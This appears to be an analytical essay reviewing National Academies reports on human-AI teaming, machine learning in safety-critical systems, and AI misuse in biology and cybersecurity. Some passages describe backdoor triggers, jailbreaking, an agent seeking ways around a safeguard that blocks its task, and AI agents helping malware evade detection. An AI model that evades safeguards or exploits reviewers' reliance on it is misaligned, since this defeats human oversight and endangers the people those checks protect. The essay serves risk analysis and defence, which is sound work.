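The National Academies describe conflicting results on whether calibrating people's trust in AI is enough to improve performance. One explanation is that calibration doesn't help when the person and the machine succeed and fail on the same cases. If an analyst can't identify a blurred vehicle in the same photographs where the software fails, knowing that the software is unreliable there gives her no better alternative. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that is worse than a person at a task if this frees the person for something more important.

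The chapter on trust is also where the committee came closest to discussing loss of control. Most research on trust assumes that the person and the machine share a goal. The committee thought this assumption should be examined, and gave the murderous computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an example. It said that a truly autonomous agent could presumably always choose to violate its orders. But it did not take this idea very far, and concentrated on how military teams adjust their local goals when conditions change quickly, which was much closer to what the sponsor had asked for.

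### A person is a weaker check than it seems

Many plans for safe AI rely on a person to review the machine's output. The value of this review depends on whether the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose that software misses one hostile vehicle in ten and an analyst working alone also misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, the pair will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of hostile vehicles. But if the software's answer sways the analyst, so that she overlooks half of the vehicles it missed, the pair will miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent. Her review still helps, but it halves the software's misses instead of cutting them by 90 percent.

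The experiments that the National Academies reviewed suggest that people are swayed in this way. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that air traffic controllers did better on their own than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Kibbe and McDowell (1995) gave image analysts recommendations from target-recognition software, and the combination rarely beat the analyst or the software working alone. In three other studies, from 1994 to 2001, people were 30 to 60 percent more likely to make an error when the machine's advice was wrong than when they had no advice.

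The committee gives no sample sizes for these studies and doesn't say whether "30–60%" is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, so the figure is probably only a rough indication of a large increase.

How the machine presents its advice also matters. Friesen and colleagues (2021) tested two displays for planning a helicopter's route. Pilots tended to follow the path when the system drew only one, even if another would have saved fuel and time. They were more likely to choose the best path when the system showed the constraints and several possible paths.

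### What explanations can and can't do

The committee distinguished a display that shows what a system is doing at the moment from an explanation, usually given afterwards, of why the system did what it did. People often group both under the term "explainable AI".

There is fairly strong evidence that good displays help. An experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), described by the National Academies, varied how much information people saw from a software agent that was sometimes wrong. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic information raised people's correct use of the agent by 11 percent and their correct rejections by 12 percent. Adding the agent's uncertainty as well raised correct use by only another 2 percent, but correct rejections by 14 percent. Information about uncertainty mainly helped people catch bad advice, which is the supervisor's most important job.

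Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether showing uncertainty increases trust and whether it adds to people's workload. The committee also describes one 1990 experiment inconsistently. In one chapter, it reports that decisions slowed when the machine's confidence was similar across its options, and in another, that they slowed when its confidence was high.

Explanations are less clearly helpful. They take time to absorb, which an operator under pressure doesn't have. They also tend to increase trust even when they contain no useful new information, so a person may rely more on a poor system because it came with an explanation. The committee accepted that a deep causal explanation of how deep-learning systems work may not be possible. Displays and explanations also help only once something draws the operator's attention to them.

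### Fifty-seven research objectives

The committee's main product was a list of 57 research objectives, which it sorted into near-term (1–5 years), mid-term (6–10 years) and far-term (up to 15 years). These are some of the more important ones for AI risk:

- **Oversight at high levels of automation.** Find ways to alert people to unusual events and quickly rebuild their understanding, on the assumption that they will not have been paying attention.
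- **Awareness of change.** Tell operators how and when a learning system's behaviour has changed.
- **Trust and control.** Study how the ability to direct a system affects trust in it, and measure distrust separately.
- **Shared bias.** Find out how human and machine errors feed into each other when both keep learning.
- **Testing.** Build facilities for testing people and AI together, and methods for finding a system's blind spots as it evolves.

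The National Academies wrote that they could not fully prioritise the objectives because all of them were important. This isn't much help to a sponsor with a limited budget. The committee also called the objectives "fundamental prerequisites" for safely introducing AI into critical operations. Taken literally, this would mean waiting until about 2037 to introduce it, but I doubt the Air Force read it that way.

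### Why testing once fails for a system that keeps changing

For about 70 years, the Air Force has tested aircraft and weapons in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, representative crews then use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails the second stage goes back to the first. Testing ends once the system can perform all its missions.

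Test results for an aircraft stay useful because the aircraft changes little in the months after it passes, but a machine-learning model may change more. The National Academies considered it certain that a model in service would encounter conditions missing from its training data and behave in unexpected ways. For instance, it might mislabel an unfamiliar object, and a commander might then use that label to choose a target. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new cases, but this produces a different model, which may do worse on cases the old one handled well. The old test results don't cover the new model, so they lose much of their value when the Air Force retrains. If it doesn't retrain, the training data matches real conditions less closely over time.

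The committee proposed making testing continuous. Aircraft and other platforms would carry instruments that record the model's inputs and outputs. Engineers would watch for departures from expected performance, retrain the model on the recorded data, and test the new version under both old and new conditions before deploying it. Developers of self-driving cars already work this way, and some of their cars save data when the AI's choice differs from the driver's. The Air Force can't simply copy them, because a forward base in wartime may not have the bandwidth to send data home. The Air Force may therefore need people who can retrain and retest models in the field.

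For systems that do safety-critical or mission-critical work, especially those that can kill, the committee also wanted a "mini-OT", a small operational test before any substantive update enters service. The idea came from the Pentagon's operational test office. It appears in the body of the report but not among the numbered recommendations, which include a more general call for testing throughout a system's life. They also include a standing "red team" of specialists to attack the Air Force's own systems and a senior official with authority over AI testing, since nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had the power to make the necessary changes.

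The red team deals with adversarial attacks, the subject of the 2018 workshop. The National Academies found that defences work against known attacks but fail against new ones, and that making a model more robust often makes it less accurate. An attacker may also plant a hidden trigger in a model, and the best available tests may not detect it before it is activated. But many published attacks require unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary military security would probably prevent.

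The committee left open how much testing is enough. It expected that later versions of a model would usually need less testing than earlier ones, depending on how much had changed. This is reasonable for an image classifier that has to learn a few new vehicles, but doubtful for frontier models, whose abilities grow so fast that a new version may do things no earlier test covered. Federal News Network reported that the committee saw the same difficulties across federal agencies, not just in the military.

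### What still holds in 2026

The teaming committee underestimated how quickly AI would improve. It expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", partly because machine learning had no model of cause and effect. One hard case it cited was a cyber operation in which nobody had seen the outcome of an action before. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and broken into the UK AI Security Institute's toughest simulated network.

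This weakens one of the committee's arguments for human oversight, that people would have to do much of the work because AI could not do it. Its other argument, that people should have authority over AI for ethical reasons, doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

The findings about people have held up better. Advances in AI have not made people more vigilant, and reviews from 2025 describe many of the same problems. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) still lists trust calibration among the field's challenges. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents changing from passive tools into active collaborators, but consider joint decision-making between people and AI underdeveloped. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reviews experiments in which real people worked with software agents, and again includes trust and bias among the critical issues. The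 National Academies held four more workshop sessions on the subject in the summer of 2024, but the resulting publication, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), is another record of proceedings and adds no new consensus.

*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) refines the idea of situation awareness. It disputes the common assumption that a supervisor should ideally know everything at all times, because what a person needs to know varies with the circumstances. This matters more as each person supervises more agents, since nobody could follow all of them in full.

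It is less clear how strongly these effects apply to today's agents. The 30 to 60 percent figure comes from decision aids of the 1990s and around 2000, which gave advice on one decision at a time. An agent that completes a long task on its own gives its supervisor far more to check, and the supervisor has done none of the work that would have helped them understand it. They are in a similar position to the helicopter pilots who saw a single path on the screen, except that the agent can also write a fluent explanation of why its result is right.

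## The US study of machine learning in safety-critical systems

Failures in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, surgical robots and power grids, can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers increasingly build machine learning into such systems, for example to help a car recognise pedestrians. The National Academies examined this practice in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, an October 2025 consensus report that describes the field as of the end of 2024. The committee found that machine-learning components make mistakes far more often than safety standards allow, and that existing learning methods can't close the gap on their own.

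### The sponsor and the committee

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $309,441 for the study, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Under the same programme, it recommended $5 million for a National Science Foundation scheme that funds research into guaranteeing the safety of machine learning. The study dealt with cars and robots, but it also fit the funder's interest in advanced AI, because its statement of task covered machine learning in general, "especially very large or complex models", in safety-critical applications. The statement listed eight sets of questions, on matters such as testing, robustness and the cost of failures. It allowed the committee to present findings and conclusions, but not recommendations.

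George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee. One of its eleven members, Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg, resigned in July 2024. The National Academies list 15 people who briefed the committee, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the study's sponsor. The committee nonetheless spent almost no time on the risks that the sponsor's programme is named after.

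### What the committee left out

In Box S-1, near the front of the report, the National Academies distinguish their subject from "AI safety" in the wider sense. They limit "safety" to physical harm to people or property. They describe the wider concerns as less well defined, and give privacy, fairness, economic inequality and ethics as examples. These concerns may well deserve "urgent and serious consideration", they add, but are outside the report's scope. Loss of control is not among the examples. The report mentions existential risks once, in the chapter on society, in a list of worries that also includes bias and poor transparency.

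The committee also did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledged that these can cause harm when they fail or people misuse them. The preface sets aside cybersecurity and the human role in safety as well.

The limit to physical systems does not appear in the National Academies' statement of task, so the committee seems to have chosen it. The limit is reasonable for a group made up largely of engineers, but it is not very sharp, because software can do physical harm without controlling any machine. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician, who then acts on it, and a chatbot could make the same suggestion.

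### The vocabulary of safety engineering

The committee adapted most of its basic definitions from an international guide to writing safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* combines how often a harm happens with how severe it is, in the simplest version by multiplying the two. For example, a machine that kills one worker every ten years and a plant that kills 100 people every thousand years each cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, although the public might find the plant much harder to accept.

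*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that society accepts in a given setting. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public must agree on it, and it changes over time. The National Academies note that the Wright brothers accepted risks in flying that people would not accept today. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, so a safe system still carries some risk. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

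A *safety integrity level* (SIL) describes how reliable a system or part of a system has to be. The levels usually run from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1, while electronic flight controls need SIL 4. Higher levels require more backup equipment, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on how people may operate the system.

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The makers of a driverless shuttle might claim that it will not hit anyone at a crossing. They would have to support this with further claims, such as that the shuttle detects a person at 60 metres and can stop within 40, and provide test results for each.

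The *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. The National Academies committee uses the term in two ways. In the summary, it equates the domain with whatever the training data covers, but in the chapter on engineering, it warns that the training data may not cover the whole domain. The difference matters for the safety case. If the shuttle's training data contains no snow, a snowy street is outside its domain under the first definition, and the shuttle should refuse to drive there. Under the second, the street could be inside the domain, and the shuttle would drive there without having learned how.

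### A gap of 30 million

The committee's central comparison uses ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model must name the object in a photograph. The National Academies put the best model's accuracy at 97.0 percent, which means an error rate of 3 percent. They give one in a billion (10⁻⁹) as a common limit on the error rate of a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component. The model's error rate is about 30 million times that limit.

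Both numbers are imprecise, but the gap between them is so large that the conclusion doesn't change. The 97.0 percent given for the best model of 2024 comes from a 2019 paper. It is probably also a "top-5" score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The National Academies' first chapter compares 95 percent with 99.99999999 percent, but the second figure has one nine too many and corresponds to one error in ten billion.

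A more serious difficulty is that ImageNet scores count errors per image, while safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. The committee gives the figure of 10⁻⁹ without a unit. If a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a model with one error per billion images would make 0.000036 errors an hour, which is 36,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But most errors on single images do no damage. The car sees a pedestrian again a tenth of a second later, and mistaking a spaniel for a terrier doesn't affect safety. The factor of 30 million therefore indicates how far apart the two fields are, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a particular car is.

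*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), an article on the Academies' website, quotes Pappas making the same comparison. It also quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich, who said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. A model can improve its average accuracy by doing very well on common scenes while doing badly on rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

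### Why backup sensors are not enough

Since no component reaches the target alone, the committee wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when a component fails. For example, they might add radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect what a camera misses. The committee did not calculate how much backup this would take.

A car might have six detectors that each miss 3 percent of pedestrians, and brake if any one of them detects a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six miss the same pedestrian is 0.03⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is just within the target. With five detectors, the chance would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is too high. But if each of the six also wrongly reports a pedestrian 3 percent of the time, the car will brake when nobody is there on about 17 percent of occasions.

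But the misses are very unlikely to be independent. Thick fog affects every camera on the car, and six models trained on the same photographs will tend to miss the same unusual people, such as someone pushing a bicycle at night. Suppose a shared cause defeats all six detectors once in a million encounters. The failure rate then can't drop below one in a million, a thousand times the target, no matter how many similar detectors the makers add. To meet the target, shared causes would have to defeat all six less than about once in four billion encounters. Different kinds of sensors help because they tend to fail for different reasons, but they may still pass their data to the same faulty software.

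In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. According to the National Academies, the car's perception system kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

### Why testing can't prove one in a billion

Even if engineers built a system that met the target, they would have great difficulty proving it. Suppose the true failure rate is p per trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers need so many clean trials that a system exactly at the limit would have had only a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

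(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 × 10⁹.

This means three billion trials without a failure, or about 95 years of testing at one trial per second. A single failure raises the required number to about 4.7 billion. The trials must also resemble real use, and they must start over if the model is retrained.

Conventional software has the same problem, so safety engineers don't rely on tests alone. They also study the design and check the code against a written specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out these principles and consider how to apply them to AI. One obstacle is that a trained model's only specification is, in effect, its training data, which can't include every possible scene. The model's internal workings are also hard to inspect for errors.

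Researchers can mathematically prove some properties of neural networks, such as that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the network's answer. But the National Academies found that these methods worked only on small networks and simple images, and were "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. Real-world changes, such as changes in the weather, are also hard to express as a limit on how much the pixels may change.

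### Four properties the committee wants from components

Since a machine learning component will make errors, the rest of the system needs warning when errors are likely. Much of the committee's technical discussion is about how a component could give this warning.

*Uncertainty quantification* means that a component reports an accurate confidence level for each input. A model is called calibrated if, for example, 99 percent of the predictions it makes with 99 percent confidence are correct. A model can also return a set of answers instead of one. In an example from the National Academies, a model is given a photograph of a fox squirrel and returns a list of labels that should include the right one 99 percent of the time. The list is longer for harder pictures. A car can use this information to slow down when it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, then look again from closer.

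*Competence modelling* covers cases where the model should not answer. A system that reads X-rays should detect when an image shows a disease that was not in its training data. This is difficult because the system can only detect differences that it has learned to represent. If every vehicle in the training data had the same kind of wheels, the model may never have learned to represent wheels, so it could miss a vehicle with a new kind. Testing a system's ability to detect new things is also difficult, because once engineers have collected examples of something new, they will usually want to train the model on them, and then the examples are no longer new. The National Academies concluded that nobody can check before deployment whether the test examples resemble the new cases the system will encounter. A system that detects when a car has left its operational domain has a related weakness,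 since it may look for fog using the car's own unreliable vision system.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow an error back to its cause, either in the training data or in use outside the model's domain. The committee describes a model that was meant to tell bears from dogs but had learned to rely on snow in the background. It could score well in tests and still fail on a bear in a summer meadow. Engineers can find such shortcuts with tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the answer, or by changing the background to see whether the answer changes, but these checks take a lot of work.

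*Robustness* means staying accurate when conditions change within a known range. On a standard test of resistance to deliberate attacks, models had not scored much above 70 percent accuracy. Ordinary changes can also hurt performance. The National Academies describe an AI system that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat such drones on a slightly altered track.

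The four properties would be useful, but they can't close the gap by themselves. A car that slows down when its confidence is low is safer only if its confidence is low when it is likely to make a mistake. A one-in-a-billion target allows very few high-confidence mistakes, and showing that they are this rare would again take billions of trials.

### Five findings and ten research gaps

The summary has five main findings:

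- **Two cultures.** Machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and the two fields must reconcile them.
- **Promise and risk.** Machine learning matches or beats people at many tasks, but in physical systems it brings risks such as classification errors and malicious attacks.
- **Rare events.** Current components fall short of safety standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. Engineers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain.
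- **A new discipline.** Safe integration needs a new kind of engineering that draws on both fields, with its own research agenda.
- **Rules and tests.** Official guidance has improved, but new standards, regulations and testing methods are still necessary.

The committee called the cultural divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers its most important finding. It wrote that the researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks. Safety engineers are more cautious, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. The finding on rare events is the most technical and the hardest to act on, because it requires components with verified accuracy, and the committee's own account shows that such verification is not feasible for large models.

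The research agenda lists ten gaps. The two that concern data are the need for better tools for deciding what to collect and the need for public benchmarks for safety-critical tasks. Unlike ImageNet, each benchmark would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. A model would have to keep the risk below a set limit even if the mix of scenarios changed, so a driving model could not make up for failures at night by driving perfectly by day.

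Other gaps are in learning algorithms, detecting shortcuts, explanations, verification, and ways to express and calibrate uncertainty about complicated predictions, such as a cyclist's future path. The last two gaps are in evaluating whole systems in use and choosing safety metrics. The committee found almost no established practice for evaluating a complete system after deployment. The agenda has no budget or timetable, although the statement of task asked what research investments were needed.

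The last chapter of the National Academies report comes close to making recommendations, which the study's assigned task had ruled out. The committee believes that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving investigators to study the accidents afterwards. It suggests a driving test for automated cars and prior review of deployment plans, similar to the way boards review experiments on people. It also wants companies to report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, as aviation already does. These are some of the most practical ideas in the report, and a regulator could adopt several of them without waiting for further research.

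### What carries over to AI agents

The study partly covered AI agents, because an agent that controls a robot is a component of a physical system. The National Academies noted that companies were already building language models into commercial products. They also warned about jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training. One of their illustrations comes from a paper on jailbreaking robots that Pappas, the chair, co-wrote. The committee judged that language models were not yet ready for safety-critical use because they could invent facts, tell users what they wanted to hear and be manipulated. It saw no feasible way to scale existing verification methods to such models.

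Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but an agent's success on difficult tasks still doesn't show that it makes fewer than one dangerous error in a billion actions. The problem of units also applies to agents, because a low error rate per step can mean a high error rate per task. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, it will make at least one such mistake in almost 10 percent of tasks that take 1,000 steps.

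The advice to plan for failure applies well to AI agents. A company can limit an agent's permissions, require approval for irreversible actions, and keep backups. It should not expect much from using a second copy of the same model to check the first, since the two will share many errors, like the six detectors trained on the same photographs. Incident reporting would also transfer, probably more easily than anything else in the study. If an agent almost deletes a hospital's records, other hospitals would benefit from hearing about it.

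Calibrated uncertainty would be valuable in an agent but is harder to define than in a model that labels images, which can give a probability for each label. An agent that writes a 40-page plan has no obvious single number to report, and the research gap the committee identified on complex predictions is much wider for agents. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has called for metrics for models that act autonomously in changing circumstances, and suggests that these may include AI agents. It also proposes $80 million to $100 million over five years for an institute on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learning with explicit reasoning. The National Academies were less enthusiastic about this approach, because such models did well mainly in simulations and had trouble with unfamiliar tasks.

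The concept of an operational domain is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. In remarks that Frueh reported, Pappas noted that safety engineers restrict the domain to get the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. A general-purpose agent is the extreme case of the second approach. Its makers can't list the situations it will encounter, and it would lose much of its value if they restricted it to the ones they had tested. Restricting it is still possible in some jobs. For example, a bank could let an agent handle only address changes and then write a fairly ordinary safety case.

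The biggest difference is that safety engineers usually assume a faulty part won't try to defeat the other parts. A camera that misses a pedestrian doesn't also interfere with the radar. But an agent trying to finish a task might look for a way around a safeguard that blocks it, and the chance that the safeguard fails would then depend on the agent's behaviour. Multiplying the two failure rates, as in the example of the six detectors, would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. The committee wanted testers to design attacks on each component, but it had outside attackers in mind. Testers of an agent would also have to consider attacks by the agent itself.

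## US assessments of AI misuse in biology and cybersecurity

Two National Academies documents examine the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, one in biology (March 2025) and one in cybersecurity (June 2026). They come closer to the risks of frontier AI than any other US academy work, including the study of safety-critical systems, which dealt with accidental harm caused by machines.

### What the biology committee had to answer

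An executive order of October 2023 required the first study. According to the National Academies, the study had to examine how AI can increase biosecurity risks, how to reduce them, and what the use of pathogen data means for national security. The Department of Defense sponsored the work. At a briefing in June 2024, officials from the department and the White House told the committee they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks.

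The resulting consensus report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It leaves out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The executive order had asked about AI in general and mentioned models trained on biological data only as one example, but the committee interpreted its task more narrowly. This narrower scope excluded most of the existing evidence, because earlier studies of AI and biological weapons had mainly tested chatbots. The committee also used no classified information and did not assess who might want to carry out an attack.

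Its main question was how much more harm someone could do with these tools than without them, which is called *uplift*. Biological engineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. The committee found that AI helps most with the design step, and it assessed three design tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Design task | Could AI tools do it in late 2024? | Likely scale of harm |
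|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules, such as toxins | Yes | Probably local |
| Modifying a known pathogen to make it more harmful | Perhaps, for very specific features | Up to an epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a new virus | No | Up to an epidemic or pandemic |

### Why missing data and laboratory work mattered

A toxin can't copy itself, so it harms only the people exposed to it, whereas a virus can spread. Viruses are also much harder to design. Biologists have measured the shapes of proteins directly for decades, and AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein sequences with structures in a public database. How contagious or harmful a virus is depends on many parts of its genome acting together, on its host and on evolution. The National Academies found that nobody had enough good data on these traits to train a model. For example, scientists had deposited more than 15 million genome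 sequences of the Covid-19 virus in one repository, but had measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of them.

The other barrier was laboratory work, because someone still has to make and test whatever the software designs. The committee thought that better design tools would not necessarily make this easier. Researchers have unusually good data on the harmless viruses used to deliver gene therapy, but even there they have AI propose many variants and then narrow them down through repeated rounds of testing.

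The committee stated without qualification that no available tool could design a new virus and that no suitable training data were known to exist. It was more cautious about modifying pathogens, writing that tools "may be capable" of modelling some features. It mostly declined to make forecasts, though it suggested that the evolution of new viruses might remain unpredictable even with the best AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because a virus whose evolution nobody can predict would be hard to control and could still be dangerous.

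### Watching for warning signs

The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of making a forecast. The Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, would develop the strategy, and agencies would decide in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. For instance, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, officials would check whether AI models had learned to predict severity. The committee expected data to be the earliest warning sign, because a model can't learn from a dataset until someone has collected it.

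It also named four capabilities to watch for: accurate prediction of how a pathogen spreads and causes disease, design of complete infectious agents, designs that need almost no laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories.

This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because officials can prepare for a capability without agreeing on when it will arrive. But the committee left the hard part, setting the thresholds, to the agencies. It also wanted the government to pay for large, public, AI-ready biological datasets and for frontier models trained on them. These would help scientists develop vaccines and drugs, but some of the datasets could be the same data that the monitoring scheme is meant to detect. The committee acknowledged this tension, but said only that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful".

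### What the AI-designed phages changed

New research challenged the committee's conclusion about new viruses within six months. In September 2025, a team including Stanford University researchers posted a preprint reporting that they had used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). The team built nearly 300 of the designs and got 16 working viruses, according to CAS, a chemistry information service. This is a success rate of about 5 percent. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural phage used as a template, so the work could lead to new treatments for infections.

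The paper's senior author, Brian Hie, had surveyed the available tools for the National Academies committee in *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), an appendix to its report. The committee's information was therefore about as good as anyone's, but its most categorical statement still went out of date almost immediately.

How far the phages overturned the committee's verdict depends on what counts as a new virus. The committee used *de novo* design to mean design without an existing example to work from, but the phage team had a template. The resulting phages were more than 90 percent similar to known ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*. The models had also not been trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. The committee's formal conclusion, which was about agents with epidemic or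 pandemic potential, therefore still stands. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* also says that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

AI can now design a working virus. In a commentary reported in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, while "the governance to safely steer it does not." They want developers to keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data, and they oppose using such data to generate viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

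The phages were also a good test of the if-then strategy. One of the committee's triggers was a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate, at which point officials should assess the risk of weapons. The committee did not say what success rate counts as predictable, so officials could reasonably argue either way about 5 percent. Treating the result as a trigger is probably wiser, since an unnecessary assessment would do little harm.

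Datasets may not provide the warning the committee hoped for. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, told Scientific American that nobody knows whether a model needs data on a particular kind of virus to design one, or whether it could extrapolate from more general data. If models can extrapolate, they could gain a dangerous ability without any dangerous dataset. Berke also said that nobody knows how long it would take to get from early viral design to full capability.

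### Chatbots, automated laboratories and DNA orders

The exclusion of general-purpose models now looks like a bigger weakness than the verdict on viruses. *BioFirewall* (2026), citing the latest *International AI Safety Report*, states that AI systems match or exceed experts on several tests of knowledge relevant to biosecurity. Claude has since designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), and laboratory tests confirmed the designs, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Neither result shows that a chatbot could guide a beginner through laboratory work. However, the committee's scope separated general AI from biological tools, and general AI now does some of the same work as those tools. The committee partly foresaw this, since it considered language models as future assistants for operating biological software.

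The committee's point about laboratory work has held up better, though it is also weakening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that link AI design to automated construction and testing, using each round of results to improve the next designs. These systems resemble the automated laboratories on the committee's watch list. But CAS notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and screen rises much faster than the cost of computing. Phage genomes are very short, so success with phages doesn't mean that researchers will soon be able to design larger viruses.

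The committee also called for more research on screening the orders customers place with companies that make DNA. It had warned that AI-designed toxins might get past this screening. In 2025 Microsoft found that some AI-generated toxic protein sequences did, and the companies involved had to patch their software.

The US government has since acted on screening. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. The same paper mentions no federal scheme like the if-then strategy.

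### Why attackers gain first in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity paper, a rapid expert consultation by three authors, has a broader scope and carries less institutional weight. Its National Academies statement of task covered how AI could help people find, fix or exploit weaknesses in software, how attackers might target AI systems, how these changes could be measured, and whether the balance between attack and defence would shift.

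The assessment judged that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. It also said that AI can reduce the steps and time needed for an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. Much of a defender's work is harder to speed up, because several teams have to coordinate and a careless repair can break something else.

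Suppose an attacker and a hospital's software supplier start looking into the same flaw at the same time. The attacker needs 30 days to exploit it. The supplier needs 5 days to write a fix, and the hospital needs another 20 to test and install it without disrupting its equipment, so the fix is in place 5 days before the attack is ready. Now suppose AI makes both the attack and the writing of the fix ten times faster, but testing and installation still take 20 days. The attacker is ready in 3 days, while the fix takes 20.5 days to write, test and install, which leaves the hospital exposed for 17.5 days.

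The saying that attackers need to succeed only once is a little too simple, though. Getting into a network is usually just the start. An intruder may then have to take many more steps, and defenders who watch the network closely could catch them at any one. The argument from compression doesn't depend on the saying, and is the stronger of the two.

In a 2026 survey of experts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57 percent said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. But more than 80 percent thought AI would very likely improve every kind of defence the survey asked about.

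Recent attacks support the claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes an attack from that February. Someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords. In another case, from June, attackers had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to help it escape detection.

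### No accepted measure of what AI can do

The consultation found no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend, or to track changes in these abilities. It also noted that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behaviour, so even experts can't fully predict what a system will do. GAO reached nearly the same conclusion five months later.

The UK's test results from December 2026 illustrate the difficulty. The simulated network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute. Experts spent five months building it and expected it to remain unsolved for some time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed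 every time.

These results show a large jump in ability but don't measure its size. If the 12 runs were independent, they show with 95 percent confidence only that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78 percent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 76 percent, so the test can't distinguish the two models or show how much harder a network they could beat. The institute will need a new test, which may not stay useful much longer than this one did.

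The test also does not settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, which fits the prediction that AI would make sophisticated attacks cheap. But the test had no active defenders, so it left out the stage where defenders have the most chances to stop an attack. A version with defenders, some of them using AI, would give much better evidence about which side benefits more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

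### How much time access limits can buy

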